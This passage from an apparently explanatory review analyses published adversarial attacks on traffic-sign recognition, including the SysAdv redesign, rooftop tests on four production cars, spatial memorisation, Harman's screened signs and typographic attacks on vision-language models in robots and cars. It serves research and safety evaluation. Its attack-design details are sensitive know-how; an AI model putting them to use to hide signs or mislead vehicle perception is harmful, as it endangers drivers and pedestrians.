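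$$p(s)\propto\left|\frac{dD}{ds}\right|=\frac{fL}{s^2}$$

As a vehicle approaches a sign that grows from 30 to 416 pixels in the image, the sign is smaller than 100 pixels in about 75% of the frames, but uniform sampling puts 18% of the optimisation in that range.

The redesigned attack, SysAdv, samples each size *s* with probability proportional to 1/*s*². It also excludes distances shorter than the braking distance or beyond the range at which the detector can find the unaltered sign, so the optimiser works only on the stretch of road where a detection could still change what the car does.

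| Detector and attack | Speed | Published attack | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

*Share of ten simulated runs in which the car crossed the stop line. The 10% required an additional smoothing term.*

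The average with both changes is about 72%, compared with 20% for the new sampling alone and 28% for the restricted range alone. The missing rows are speeds excluded because the car did not reliably stop even for an unaltered sign.

When the detector was tested alone, the redesign raised FTE's average success rate against YOLOv5 only from 41% to 62%. A modest average gain, if it comes at the right distances, can therefore turn an attack with no effect on the car into one that usually makes it run the sign.

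Violations also occurred in some system-level tests of the published attacks. With gentle braking at 35 mph, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 was followed by violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware.AI, another open-source system. Some of these violations may have happened without the attack, because gentle braking from 35 mph takes 36 m and YOLOv5 found even the unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames from 35 to 40 m. Runs with an unaltered sign at these settings would show how many of the violations the attack caused.

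A published T-shirt pattern also hid pedestrians well enough to cause collisions in 47% of runs on average, and 82% after the redesign. Wang and colleagues inserted the patterns into the video digitally for this test, so the rates don't account for any effectiveness lost in printing.

The simulation also deletes each detection at random, independently of the previous frame, which probably makes the car perform better than it would on a road. Six misses in a row are enough to make Apollo's tracker drop the sign. If a detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance of missing any given six in a row is about 5%. Real misses cluster because the light, background and angle change slowly, so long runs of misses are more likely than the simulation assumes.

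### Sign readers in cars on sale

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried the same three attacks on four production cars. The cars were 2023 or 2024 models, each from a different one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. All four are on a published list of five (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers do not reveal which four or which results belong to which car.

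The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Running three attacks on each detector gave six patterns for each kind of sign. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limit signs, and one could read both, so there were five combinations of car and sign, and 30 tests. The researchers ran each test three times on the roof of a car park, in afternoon sun, driving toward the sign from about 50 m away at 5 mph.

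An attack counted as successful if the car's driver display failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a 25 mph speed limit at the moment the car passed the sign. Success therefore means that the driver gets no reminder, not that the car runs the stop sign, although some systems also react to signs automatically.

| Car | Sign | Patterns that worked | Remembers a sign after it disappears |
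|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The attack failed in every run of 28 of the 30 tests and worked in all three runs of the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for their patterns on unfamiliar detectors. Those earlier results did not predict which attack would work. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and had previously worked on one unidentified production car, but it failed in every run here. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, yet one of its patterns hid the stop sign from C2 every time.

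Comparing 6.67% with 51.6% exaggerates how much safer the cars are than research models. The 51.6% is measured over detectors' individual outputs, while the 6.67% is measured over a car's whole approach, during which a single detection may be enough to defeat the attack.

The slow speed also gave the cars more time to recognise the sign. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m, but at 35 mph it takes about 3. An attack with an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second would hide it for the whole approach 51% of the time at 35 mph, but less than 1% of the time at 5 mph. An attack that failed in the rooftop test could therefore do better at normal road speeds.

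Three runs per test give little information about any single combination. For three failures in three runs, the interval formula used earlier for the turtle photographs gives an upper limit of 56% on the true success rate. But all 84 runs of the 28 failed tests were failures, so it is very unlikely that many of these tests have high true success rates.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by all five brands on the list, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. Toyota accounts for more than 40% of the cars counted, so if its Camry was the untested car, the share would fall to about 19%.

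### Cars that remember a sign

The researchers found one possible reason for the low success rate. They parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away and waited for 20 to 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, even after a minute. An ordinary tracker typically discards an object within three seconds, but these cars keep both the sign and its location in memory until they have passed it, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation.

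In a car that stores the signs it detects, a hiding attack has to work whenever the car could store the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its average success rate is 50%, but a hiding attack with this pattern would fail and an appearing attack would succeed.

Memory explains less of the production results than this suggests. C1 resisted all six patterns even though it is the only car without memory, and C2 has memory but was the only car fooled by any pattern. Four cars are too few to separate the effect of memory from differences between their detectors. The researchers describe memory only as a possible major factor.

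To estimate the effect without access to production cars, they divide the approach of length *d* into *n* ranges and measure the average success rate *fᵢ* in each. If a car travelling at speed *v* needs *t* seconds of detection to memorise a sign, the system-level success rates for hiding and appearing attacks are

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}\qquad\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

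The exponent is the number of chances the system has to memorise the sign within one range. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack succeeds 97% of the time.

| Attack | Hidden frames, own detector | SysHA, own detector | Hidden frames, other detectors | SysHA, other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
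| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

*Results with printed stop signs. "Own detector" is the one for which the researchers designed the pattern.*

The system-level rates depend heavily on *t*, but the stationary tests showed only that one second is enough, so the researchers averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. At 30 mph, the formula gives SIB a rate of about 70% if the car needs a full second and about 0.1% if it needs a single frame. The published average is 45.1%.

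SysHA also measures what the display shows, not whether a car can stop. It counts a detection 5 m from the sign as a failed attack, but that is about 10 m too late for a car that brakes by itself at 30 mph. If only the frames from 15 to 30 m count, the same measurements give SIB at least 94% on its own detector, whatever the value of *t* in that range. An attack can therefore fail to keep a sign off the display and still prevent an automatic system from detecting the sign in time to stop.

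Appearing attacks look more threatening under the formula than in frame-by-frame scores. On the detector it was designed for, SIB's appearing attack succeeded in only about a third as many frames as its hiding attack, but its system-level rate was 87.6%, compared with 64.2% on other detectors. An improved design that raised an appearing attack's average success per frame by 22 points raised its system-level rate only from 98.2% to 100%, because one success was already easy to get. These rates are calculated, and the researchers tested only hiding attacks on the production cars, so it is unknown whether false signs would succeed there as often as the formula predicts.

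A map might also correct a misread sign. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that laser sensors cannot, because the task relies on camera images. For 12 of the 13 brands that offer sign reading, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the system uses anything besides the camera. Their temporary signs were on no map, so a map cannot explain why the attacks failed. For the same reason, the test does not show what a car with a good map would do at a real junction.

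### One car and many candidate signs

Five years earlier, in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman had reported a much higher success rate on a single production car. They altered speed limit signs so that a classifier would read a different limit. They then drove the car around a test track for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

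The 40% success rate differs from 6.67% largely because of selection. Morgulis and colleagues had no access to the car's software either, but they started with about 1,500 candidate signs, displayed them on a screen and photographed them from many positions. They kept about 100 that consistently misled a classifier not used in the design, then chose a smaller set by hand to print. The 40% applies only to that set. Wang and colleagues tested six patterns per sign type, with no comparable screening.

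The car-park test shows that an attacker who copies a published method will usually fail, but an attacker who can make many signs and try them on the right model of car may well find one that works reliably, as the Harman test shows. If each screened sign has an independent 40% chance of working, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five works. One car from 2019 or earlier is weak evidence about today's cars, though C2's stop-sign reader shows that reliable failures were still possible in a recent model.

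The two groups also counted successes differently. If the car ignored a sign, Wang and colleagues would have recorded a success, but Morgulis and colleagues recorded a failure because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign reasonable. On the Harman track, some signs made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, which counted as a success even though the car had not read a wrong limit.

A car's memory of earlier readings could make it easier or harder to cause a wrong speed limit, depending on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the attack has to work in the last stretch before the sign; otherwise, it has to work when the car first reads the sign. Wang and colleagues left this question to future work.

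### Would an attacker use an adversarial sign?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that the stop-sign scenario assumes an attacker who oddly ignores easier methods. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign over works in any light and from any angle.

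They add that signs already blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack the signs they should have. Self-driving cars have to be safe in those cases anyway, and a car that copes with a missing sign should also cope with a hidden one. They also doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny perturbations if it recognises ordinary signs less well.

Putting a bag over the sign would presumably have been more reliable than using the published patterns, because it would have hidden the sign from all four cars, while the patterns had no effect in 28 of 30 production tests. Producing a false reading didn't require a computed pattern either. In the memory tests, three cars memorised an ordinary sign after seeing it for one second.

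But people can also easily notice a bagged or missing sign, report it and replace it. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. Morgulis and colleagues limited their changes to shades of grey so that the signs might pass for worn or sun-damaged ones. Unlike vandalism, an adversarial sign could also affect only one model of car while human drivers and other cars continue to stop.

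These replies show why some attackers might prefer an adversarial sign, but not that the change must be invisible. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that an attacker could target only with an indistinguishable perturbation and found no convincing example. The stickers and posters that have fooled detectors on roads are plainly visible, so limits on pixel changes poorly describe what a physical attacker can do.

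### Driving models that read text

A vision-language model can read words in a scene, so an attacker may be able to mislead it with ordinary writing, which researchers call a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average in a benchmark called SCAM. Synthetic text had about the same effect as real handwriting.

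Models differ widely in how easily text misleads them. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) conclude that no single defence will suit every model, and note that real attacks would also vary in letter size and viewing conditions.

Text can influence actions as well as labels. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) cites an attack called CHAI, in which words in the scene changed what a robot did. The paper itself studies text that makes a model reason for longer than it should. This delay could matter in a car even if the final answer is right, because a car at 35 mph travels about 16 m in a second.

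Unlike the first adversarial images, writing doesn't fail under a slight zoom, because its shapes are coarse and models learn to read them at many sizes and angles. With the camera from the earlier examples, a letter 20 cm high is still 10 pixels high at 20 m. If a model follows the text as an instruction or treats it as true, it will probably do so in every frame where the text is readable. A vote over frames would then confirm the error, and a system that stores what it has read could keep the error after the text is out of view.
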